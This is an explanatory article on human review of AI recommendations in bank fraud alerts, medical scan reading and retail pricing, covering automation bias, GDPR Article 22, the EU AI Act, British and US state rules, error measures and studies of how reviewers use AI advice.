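# Human review of AI recommendations in finance, healthcare and retail

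## What human review of an AI recommendation is

Human review of an AI recommendation means that a person examines an AI system's proposal and can reject it. Banks use AI to flag payments that may be fraudulent, hospitals use it to look for disease in scans, and shops use it to choose prices and offers. Laws, regulators and company policies call for people to check this work, but what counts as a check varies widely.

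A British bank's fraud software flags a customer's transfer to an account she has never paid before. Under regulations in force since 30 October 2024, the bank may hold the payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. It has until the end of the next business day to establish those grounds, and the flag alone may not be enough. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) describes an unusual payment as "only a basis for further enquiry", which may then call for judgement. So a bank employee asks the customer what the payment is for, then releases or refuses it.

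In a hospital, an AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the brain is bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the same images and agrees with the tool or overrides it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to set out a general framework for overseeing AI. In the paper's example, a senior radiologist also audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the change in a model's performance over time.

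On the delivery platform Instacart, some shoppers saw a dozen eggs from a Safeway store in Washington, D.C., priced at $3.99 while others saw them at $4.79 at the same time. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports tests in which 437 volunteers filled identical baskets. In the 193 usable submissions, 74% of items had more than one price, with the highest up to 23% above the lowest. It is doubtful that these prices were personalised, meaning chosen from data about each shopper. The researchers found no statistically meaningful link with age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, and Instacart maintains that its tests never used personal data. A personalised price would look the same on the screen, and in a system of this kind nobody approves the price each shopper sees.

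### Recommendation and decision

The brain-scan tool produces a recommendation, an output that has no effect until a person adopts it. The egg price is an autonomous decision because it takes effect without a person judging the case. The bank transfer can involve both. If the software flags the payment and freezes it at the same moment, the freeze is an autonomous decision that affects the customer immediately, while the suspicion of fraud is still a recommendation that a person has yet to review.

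The same type of software can produce either a recommendation or an automatic decision. Companies use pricing algorithms either to recommend prices or to set them automatically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026). A hospital could likewise let the scan tool sort patients by urgency with hardly any human involvement.

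The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a process with a human operator becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. When reviewers rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS says its owner should treat it as though it operated alone. Laws use different tests to distinguish assisted from automated decisions.

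Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People with this bias either disregard contrary information or don't look for it, and time pressure makes both more likely. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms markedly less accurately when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. Agreement with a machine is not evidence of the bias. Spanish police followed the risk ratings of VioGén, a domestic-violence tool, in 95% of cases, which could be because the tool was good or because officers were inattentive. To find out which, a reviewer would have to examine the cases in which the tool was wrong.

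### Before, during and after

Under human-in-the-loop review, a person must examine the recommendation before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist checks the system's finding on a scan, or a bank employee decides whether to release a held transfer. Under human-on-the-loop monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A fraud manager might track the number of frozen payments through the day and switch off a detection rule that has started blocking customers' rent payments. Correction comes later, when someone finds a mistake in the records and fixes what they can.

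The timing of a review matters most where the harm is hard to undo. A shop can refund an overcharge, but the harm from a missed brain haemorrhage may be irreversible. Payments fall between the two. A British bank that delays a transfer under the 2024 regulations owes the customer any interest and charges that the delay directly caused. The Financial Conduct Authority explains that the bank does not owe compensation for an investment the customer could not make in time.

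Review before the act is therefore the safest arrangement in theory, but also the slowest, since every case waits for a person. Monitoring removes the wait but requires long stretches of passive watching, for which Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited. Later correction can cover many cases with little effort, but only after the errors have happened.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by what the overseer can change. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides a single output, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In systemic oversight, a person changes the system or the task around it. For example, a developer who sees drift over many scans may retrain the model. Compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles, such as a radiologist who overrides a reading and then reports a pattern of similar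 errors.

### Why banks, hospitals and shops review differently

Fraud alerts suit case-by-case examination because the reviewer can investigate each one by checking the payment and the account's history and by calling the person who ordered the payment. The software also narrows an unmanageable number of payments to a queue, although the queue may still be long.

A diagnosis goes to a clinician for different reasons, one legal and one practical. Licensing laws generally reserve diagnosis for qualified professionals, and when a doctor adopts a tool's finding, it becomes her diagnosis. The EDPS observes that oversight of a system that looks for disease in MRI scans might be effective only if the reviewer has the relevant expertise. A layperson shown a highlighted area of the brain would have little basis for disagreeing with the system.

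Neither arrangement works for prices. Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 830,000 hours, a full year's work for more than 450 people. The reviewers would find almost nothing, because $4.79 is an ordinary price for eggs. Any problem would lie in the difference between that price and what other shoppers see. Shoppers can't see that difference either. "You don't see what's on everyone else's browser," the retail analyst Neil Saunders says in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). Groundwork Collaborative and its partners found the differences because their volunteers shopped at the same time and handed over screenshots. A retailer that wants to check its own system similarly has to use its records to compare what whole groups of customers paid or were offered.

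Banks and hospitals also need to look at overall patterns, in addition to individual cases. The Financial Conduct Authority wants firms to record how many payments they delay, why, for how long and with what result, and whether they had identified the payer as vulnerable. A bank can use these records to check whether it delays vulnerable customers' payments more often than other people's, which it couldn't tell from any single case.

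### Where a requirement comes from

Anyone who has to set up a review should first check whether the text that calls for it is binding, because some are not.

Statutes and the regulations made under them bind everyone within their scope. They include the four-day limit on holding a payment and the bank's duty to tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have recently enacted restrictions on using shoppers' personal data to set the prices they pay, the first two mainly for groceries. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law. In November 2026 the New York City Council voted to ban surveillance pricing (setting prices from people's personal data), but the bill still had to go to the mayor for signature.

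Guidance is a regulator's account of how it reads the law and what it hopes to see. The Financial Conduct Authority's document uses "must" for what the regulations impose, and phrases such as "in our view", "we expect" and "we encourage" for the regulator's own position. After consulting the industry, the regulator softened one passage, on banks exchanging information about delayed payments, from "should share" to "encourage to share". A bank that disregards an encouragement breaks no law, though one that disregards an expectation will probably have to explain itself to its supervisor. Regulators can also make binding rules under powers given by statute. The Consumer Duty, the UK regulator's rules on how financial firms treat customers, is one example, and the guidance refers to it repeatedly.

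Some official texts add no duties. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued the *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026) with the banking regulators. The statement covers what banks may tell customers about suspicious transactions, and FinCEN says it does not change legal requirements or create new supervisory expectations.

Professional rules bind the practitioner rather than the institution. A doctor can lose her licence over a careless diagnosis, and the hospital's contract with a software vendor will not protect her. Company policy gives outsiders the least protection, because staff have to follow it but the company can rewrite it. Instacart ended its price tests on 22 December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and promised that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would see the same prices. Customers might have wanted a law to guarantee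 this, but the protection lasts only as long as Instacart keeps its promise. Target, by contrast, accepted a ban on using location tracking to raise prices when it settled a case that California prosecutors had brought in 2022. Target denied personalising prices. It cannot drop the ban as it could drop a policy, but the ban does not apply to any other retailer.

### What review is for

People ask for human review for at least four reasons: to catch the machine's errors, to ensure different groups are treated fairly, to make someone answerable for the outcome, and to give the affected person someone to appeal to. These purposes are easy to confuse, and a design that serves one can fail another.

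The employee who telephones the payer may catch the software's mistake, and the call gives the payer a chance to explain. But she sees one payment at a time, so she will not notice if the software flags customers from one neighbourhood twice as often as the rest. A team that samples past decisions could notice this, but its work does not help customers whose cases fall outside the sample. The EDPS warns that such people may suffer errors with no immediate route to redress.

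Human review can also make someone accountable for decisions without making the decisions accurate. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management rewarded volume, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. Wrong notices went out even though someone was responsible at every step. Gaube and colleagues describe the general danger as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. A reviewer in that position mainly serves to take the blame.

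Secrecy can also prevent an appeal, even when the review is careful. When a US bank suspects a crime, it may file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities, and it must not disclose the report to the customer. The 2026 joint statement lets banks tell customers more than many had assumed. According to Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a law-firm summary, a bank can typically tell a customer that a delay or account closure may relate to suspected fraud, and can ask what a transaction was for. The customer can answer those questions, but she still can't contest a SAR because the bank may not reveal that it exists.

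### Counting the errors

Three numbers are often used to measure whether a review catches errors. Suppose a bank processes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 500 payments, and 80 of those are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the target condition, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 80 of 500, or 16%. About five in six alerts the reviewer checks will therefore be false alarms, even though the system misses only one fraud in five.

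Overall accuracy is a poor guide when so few payments should be flagged. This software gets 9,560 of the 10,000 payments right, or 95.6%, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99% right.

The low precision comes largely from the low base rate. Suppose that only 10 payments in 10,000 were fraudulent, and that the software still caught 80% of them and flagged the same proportion of legitimate payments. It would then raise about 430 alerts to find 8 frauds, and precision would drop below 2%, even though the software was no worse at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. A bank that buys a system because it did well in a trial with a high proportion of fraud may find that precision is lower in actual use.

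Reviewing only the alerts cannot raise sensitivity above the software's 80%. A perfect reviewer would clear all 420 false alarms and stop all 80 flagged frauds, but she would never see the 20 frauds that the software missed. If she wrongly cleared 8 of the flagged frauds, perhaps because she had grown used to false alarms, sensitivity would fall to 72%. A radiologist who reads every scan, flagged or not, can also find what the tool missed.

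Whether a false alarm or a missed case matters more depends on the work. The EDPS contrasts a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment, which inconveniences a customer, with a hospital that fails to detect a breast cancer. A hospital will usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer. Measuring these errors is of little use for personalised prices, because there is no correct answer to compare with the price one shopper is offered for eggs.

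## When the law requires a person, and what counts as review

The best-known general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It covers banks, hospitals and shops. To find out whether it requires a person in a given case, a company has to answer four questions in order: whether the decision is solely automated, whether its effect is serious enough, whether an exception allows the automation, and what a reviewer must then be able to do. Article 22 does not apply if a person really makes the decision or if its effect is too minor.

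Other laws may still apply. The EU's AI Act imposes duties based on a system's purpose, regardless of who makes the final decision. The rules in Britain, California and Colorado each differ on some of the four questions.

### Is the decision solely automated?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee click "approve", though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The company cannot fabricate human involvement, and an employee who routinely applies a machine's output without influencing the result does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

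A company also needs evidence that its reviewers do this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

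Who makes the decision is less clear when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant with a poor SCHUFA rating was refused a loan and asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

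The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case (C-634/21) in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation, and it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank to explain a score it had not calculated, while the agency that could explain the score would have had no duty to do so.

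The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another also weighs income and account history and refuses 60. The ruling plainly covers the first lender and may not cover the second, whether or not the score is accurate. A high rate of agreement with a score can be strong evidence that a lender draws strongly on it, but does not prove automation bias.

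The same reasoning could extend to a fraud score that a software company sells to a bank. It is less clear whether it covers a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow the hospital's own tool. The patient can ask the hospital about both the tool and the diagnosis, so there is no gap to close. The EDPS advises treating any heavily relied-on system as though it operated alone, which would cover the hospital too, but it states that its paper offers no legal interpretation.

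### Is the effect serious enough?

A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a statutory benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under the 2018 guidelines, an effect is significant if it can substantially alter a person's circumstances or choices, is prolonged or permanent, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

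The rules on automated decisions can apply even when the sum at stake is small. In February 2025, the Court of Justice decided a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the courts dealt with the case under those rules. Going without a phone contract shuts a person out of much of ordinary life, so the monthly price is a poor measure of the harm.

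Most personalised offers do not meet the threshold. Missing a 50-cent coupon for coffee, for example, does not significantly affect a shopper. Under the 2018 guidelines, targeted advertising typically has no significant effect either, although it may if the advertiser exploits a person's known vulnerabilities. Personalised prices can also meet the threshold when they are high enough to bar someone from a product or service.

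A blocked card may or may not affect a customer significantly. If her card fails at a supermarket till and she pays with another, the block is an inconvenience. If it lasts ten days and stops her rent payment, the effect is probably significant. The software usually cannot predict which will happen when it blocks the card, so a bank would be wise to plan for the serious case.

### Does an exception apply?

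A company may make a solely automated decision with serious effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions that use health or other sensitive data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

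The data-protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. Automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. An online lender that receives 5,000 applications a day can argue that its staff could not read them all, but a credit union that receives 20 would struggle to argue this.

People must give consent freely, and a lender that decides every loan application automatically will find it hard to show that applicants had a real choice. It could solve this by letting applicants choose to have an employee decide instead, but it would then need enough trained employees to make those decisions.

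SCHUFA had no loan contract with the applicant, so it could not easily rely on contractual necessity. The Court of Justice left the German court to check whether a provision of German law authorised the scoring and met the GDPR's conditions.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

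EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Changing the right to a permission probably matters less than EDRi suggests, because a company would need one of the same three grounds under either wording. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice already treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

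The contract clause matters more because it would free the credit union from having to explain why its staff could not read 20 applications a day. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* warns that companies could justify automated decisions more easily wherever there is a contract. But *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a business submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that regulators' practice might stay the same because companies might still have to consider human decision-making as an alternative.

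According to EDRi's assessment, an early compromise draft in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, deleted the amendment and left Article 22 unchanged. A second draft reintroduced an amendment, but, as Germany complained in its submission, it hardly differed from the present law.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, appears to restore the wording "the right not to be subject". However, its preamble seems to keep the Commission's main point that a company is not prevented from automating a decision just because a person could also make it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. A preamble guides courts in interpreting a law but is not binding by itself, so a lender would gain a useful argument rather than clear permission.

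Agreement was due in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT. The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, the day the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries of the position by SCL, a technology law publisher, and by White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describe changes to other parts of the GDPR but do not mention Article 22. A company planning around the amendment therefore needs to check the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26, to see whether the May wording survived.

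The European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, and White reports that negotiations cannot begin until Parliament does. In June 2026 two parliamentary committees published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil-liberties text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Companies have to follow Article 22 as it stands until an agreed text takes effect.

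### What must the reviewer be able to do?

The legal consequences depend on whether a person reviews an application before or after the bank decides. If a loan officer genuinely considers each application before the bank answers, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the bank lets software refuse applicants under one of the exceptions, an employee has to reconsider the case when an applicant asks. Reviewing on request is cheaper, but it does not help applicants who do not know they can ask or who give up.

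At either point the reviewer needs the authority to change the result. The EDPS gives the example of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An employee who can only recommend that a manager reopen a loan refusal is in much the same position, unless the manager then looks at the case properly.

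The reviewer also needs more than the machine's answer. If her screen shows only a score and the word "refuse", she cannot consider all the relevant data. She needs the application, the main data behind the score and whatever the applicant has said in reply. If the credit agency has mixed up two people with the same name, the score will look normal, and only the underlying records or the applicant can reveal the mistake.

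The applicant also needs an explanation, because without one she has little to contest. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the applicant's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

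None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, but the duty to consider the relevant data implies one. A reviewer who handles 200 refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That may be enough time to spot a missing document, but it is not enough to read three months of bank statements and call the applicant.

EU consumer-credit law goes further than Article 22. Under a 2023 directive whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can demand human intervention if any part of her creditworthiness assessment is automated. She can obtain an explanation, give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A loan officer's signature on the refusal therefore does not exempt the lender.

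The legal tests cover the reviewer's powers and conduct, but not whether her review improves decisions. Under the stricter definition in the EDPS's paper, human oversight is meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. A conscientious reviewer with full authority could satisfy Article 22 and still make the decisions worse, for example by overturning sound refusals when applicants argue well.

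### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

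Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that uses a high-risk credit model must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither article requires a person to check every case. A bank could let its model decide thousands of applications while trained employees monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong, an arrangement called human-on-the-loop monitoring. Article 14 is stricter about AI systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. It generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but it has no equivalent rule for credit scoring. A lender can therefore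 comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if it refuses loans automatically without a valid exception.

Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A bank may therefore owe these duties for its loan model but not for the model that blocks cards. Article 22 has no such exclusion, so it can still apply to the block. A bank that uses one model both to spot forged applications and to set credit limits would be unwise to classify the whole model as fraud detection.

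The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them in the AI part of its Omnibus package, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to SCL. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices. A bank that installs a credit model before December 2027 still has to comply with the GDPR from the first day.

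### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A British company may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people without having to show contractual necessity, consent or authorisation by law. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must also tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

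The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, a company must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. For now, British and French lenders would probably judge human involvement in much the same way, but a French lender needs an exception to automate a refusal, while a British lender mostly does not.

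California's rules on automated decision-making technology come from the state's privacy agency, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions. Human involvement takes a system outside the definition only if the person:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
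- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is the most practical of the three definitions, because an auditor can check each part against training records, case files and the reviewer's powers. A business that does not meet it must notify people before using the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. The business must generally let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result.

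In California, significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not advertising. The rules have limited reach over banks and hospitals because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial-privacy law, as well as much medical information. An ordinary bank loan may therefore fall outside the rules, while an employer's hiring software would be covered.

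Colorado took another approach in 2024 with a law on AI in "consequential decisions", such as those on loans and healthcare. The law covered any system that was a substantial factor in the decision, so a company could not avoid it just by having a person sign off. It let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. Whether the new law applies still depends on how much the technology influences the decision, and it provides for explanations, corrections of wrong data and human review after an adverse outcome. The legislature has moved the start date twice, so companies should check the current text before they build a process around it.

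### Five systems compared

The table applies the four questions to five common systems under EU law, with the AI Act in the last column.

| System | Solely automated? | Serious effect? | Exception needed? | What a reviewer must be able to do | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Yes, unless an officer weighs more than the score | Yes | Yes, if automated | Reconsider the application and reverse the refusal | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
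| Card block | Usually, when the block begins | Depends on its length and what it stops | Yes, if the effect is serious | Hear the customer and lift the block | No, if used to detect fraud |
| Money-laundering alert | No, if it only opens an inquiry | Not until the bank acts against the customer | Not for the alert alone | Investigate and close the alert | Not on the list |
| Scan reading | No, if a clinician makes the diagnosis | Yes | Yes, under the stricter test for health data, if automated | Examine the scan and reject the finding | Often, from 2 August 2028 |
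| Coupon engine | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Nothing for an ordinary coupon | No |

Whether the law requires a person, and what counts as review, depends on how an organisation uses the software. Many lenders could automate approvals and send every proposed refusal to an officer. This concentrates human review where applicants have most to lose, but the officer must be free to approve the loan. If her manager expects her to confirm every low score, the lender is relying on the score much as the banks did in the SCHUFA case.

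Whether a hospital's decisions are solely automated depends on how it uses the tool. If a radiologist reads every scan, the tool only recommends. If the hospital lets the tool clear scans as normal without anyone checking them, a patient with a missed tumour has received a solely automated decision with a very serious effect. Medical device rules separately limit the uses for which the manufacturer may sell the tool.

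A money-laundering alert does not affect the customer while an analyst investigates it, but closing her account because of the alert does. From July 2027, Article 76 of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention in some decisions of this kind. The coupon engine is the only one of the five that can normally run without anyone reviewing individual cases, although pricing laws in some American states restrict the personal data it may use.

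## Setting up a review in which people catch errors

A reviewer can have all the authority the law requires and still approve incorrect AI recommendations. Whether she catches the errors depends largely on choices the organisation makes before she starts: who reviews, whether she forms a view before seeing the recommendation, what explanation comes with it, how long she has, and what happens to her if she disagrees.

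Adding a person does not guarantee a better decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, by a small gap of 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created content. Combinations gained when people alone were better than the AI and lost when the AI alone was better.

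A reviewer can catch many of the software's errors and still lower overall accuracy. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer working alone is right in 80. If she corrects five of the software's ten errors but also overrides ten of its correct answers, the two together are right in 85 cases, five fewer than the software alone.

Beating both the person and the machine is a demanding standard, though. Gaube and colleagues describe three goals for oversight, each harder than the one before: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where person and system together outperform either alone. A lender with no legal ground for refusing loans automatically cannot run the software by itself, so it may care more about whether its staff do better with the AI than without it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people generally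 did.

### Who reviews

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the software lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) model this in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on judges and risk scores. An algorithm makes a prediction, f(X), from recorded facts, X, such as a defendant's age and criminal history. A judge's prediction, g(X, U, ε), also draws on unrecorded facts, U, such as signs of remorse, but is affected by noise, ε, such as her tiredness or the defendant's manner. She improves on the algorithm only if she gains more from U than she loses to ε and to her inconsistency. For a loan officer, U might be a letter explaining that an applicant missed two payments while in hospital. An applicant's confident voice on the telephone is probably noise.

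People differ in how well they tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an American study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm when they departed from its advice. Those judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses were poor predictors of misconduct. Before appointing reviewers, an organisation could test candidates on past cases with known outcomes, which is a better guide than seniority.

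Professional experience also gives little protection against a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan.

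The researchers trained models to predict these results. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model's advice and 477 had a generic model's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

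The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without an AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair model removed that tendency, while the generic model led them to favour men. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time, but as a group they earned no more than colleagues without an AI. Their choices gained little of the AI's accuracy and picked up some of its bias. Making twelve choices on a website is not much like a lending job, but the experiment gives a bank no reason to expect its loan officers to filter out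 a model's discrimination. The bank would do better to correct the model first and then compare outcomes across groups of applicants.

### Whether to judge before seeing the answer

The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. A loan officer who has already read "refuse" may go through the file looking for reasons to refuse. Judging first protects her from this and leaves a record. If she wrote "approve", changed it to "refuse" after seeing the recommendation, and the applicant later won an appeal, her employer can see how the recommendation affected her judgement.

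The JRC experiment hints that committing to a view first may make people slow to accept a correct recommendation. Every participant stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before making any choices, and those who had AI advice then made little use of it. But because all the participants did this, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the order made any difference.

A clearer drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job herself. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied a task where this would take a lot of work. When a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, an order to pay without a contested hearing. Court staff in Los Angeles must first check that the creditor has met certain legal requirements, using files that average about 55 pages. The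 researchers built a tool that uses a large language model to assess seven of these requirements and cites the passages it relied on.

The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students, who trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly assigned students to work with or without the tool, and each group produced half the case reviews. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and 25.9% faster. They gained most where they had to search many pages for the answer. They made 62% fewer errors when checking how much was owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt.

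If the students had been required to answer each question before seeing the tool's answer, they would have had to do the searching themselves and would have lost most of the time saved. Whether reviewers should judge before or after seeing the tool's answer therefore depends on whether checking an answer is quicker than finding it. A bank employee can compare a quoted salary with a payslip in seconds, so there is little reason to hide the quotation from her. But an officer deciding whether to believe an applicant's account of her missed payments has nothing to look up, so it is worth protecting the officer's first impression by asking for it before showing the tool's answer. An employer that can't do this for every case could ask reviewers to judge first on a random one in ten.

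An organisation that uses two reviewers, an arrangement known as the four-eyes principle, must also choose whether the second sees the first's decision. If she does, she can question the reasoning behind it but may also defer to the first reviewer. If both work independently, neither influences the other, but the organisation pays for two full reviews.

### What explanation the reviewer sees

Explanations can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation.

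The JRC's participants also had explanations, in the form of plus and minus signs for each characteristic. Anyone using the generic model could see that an applicant had gained points for being male, but this did not make participants less likely to follow the model's recommendations. Weights of this kind show how the software reached its output, but don't help a reviewer find out that an applicant's income figure is wrong.

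When the court tool reported, for example, the date of a debtor's last payment, it quoted the source sentence and linked to the page so that students could check it. Students corrected most of the tool's mistakes. But on nearly every requirement, students with the tool accepted a few errors that students without it had avoided. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

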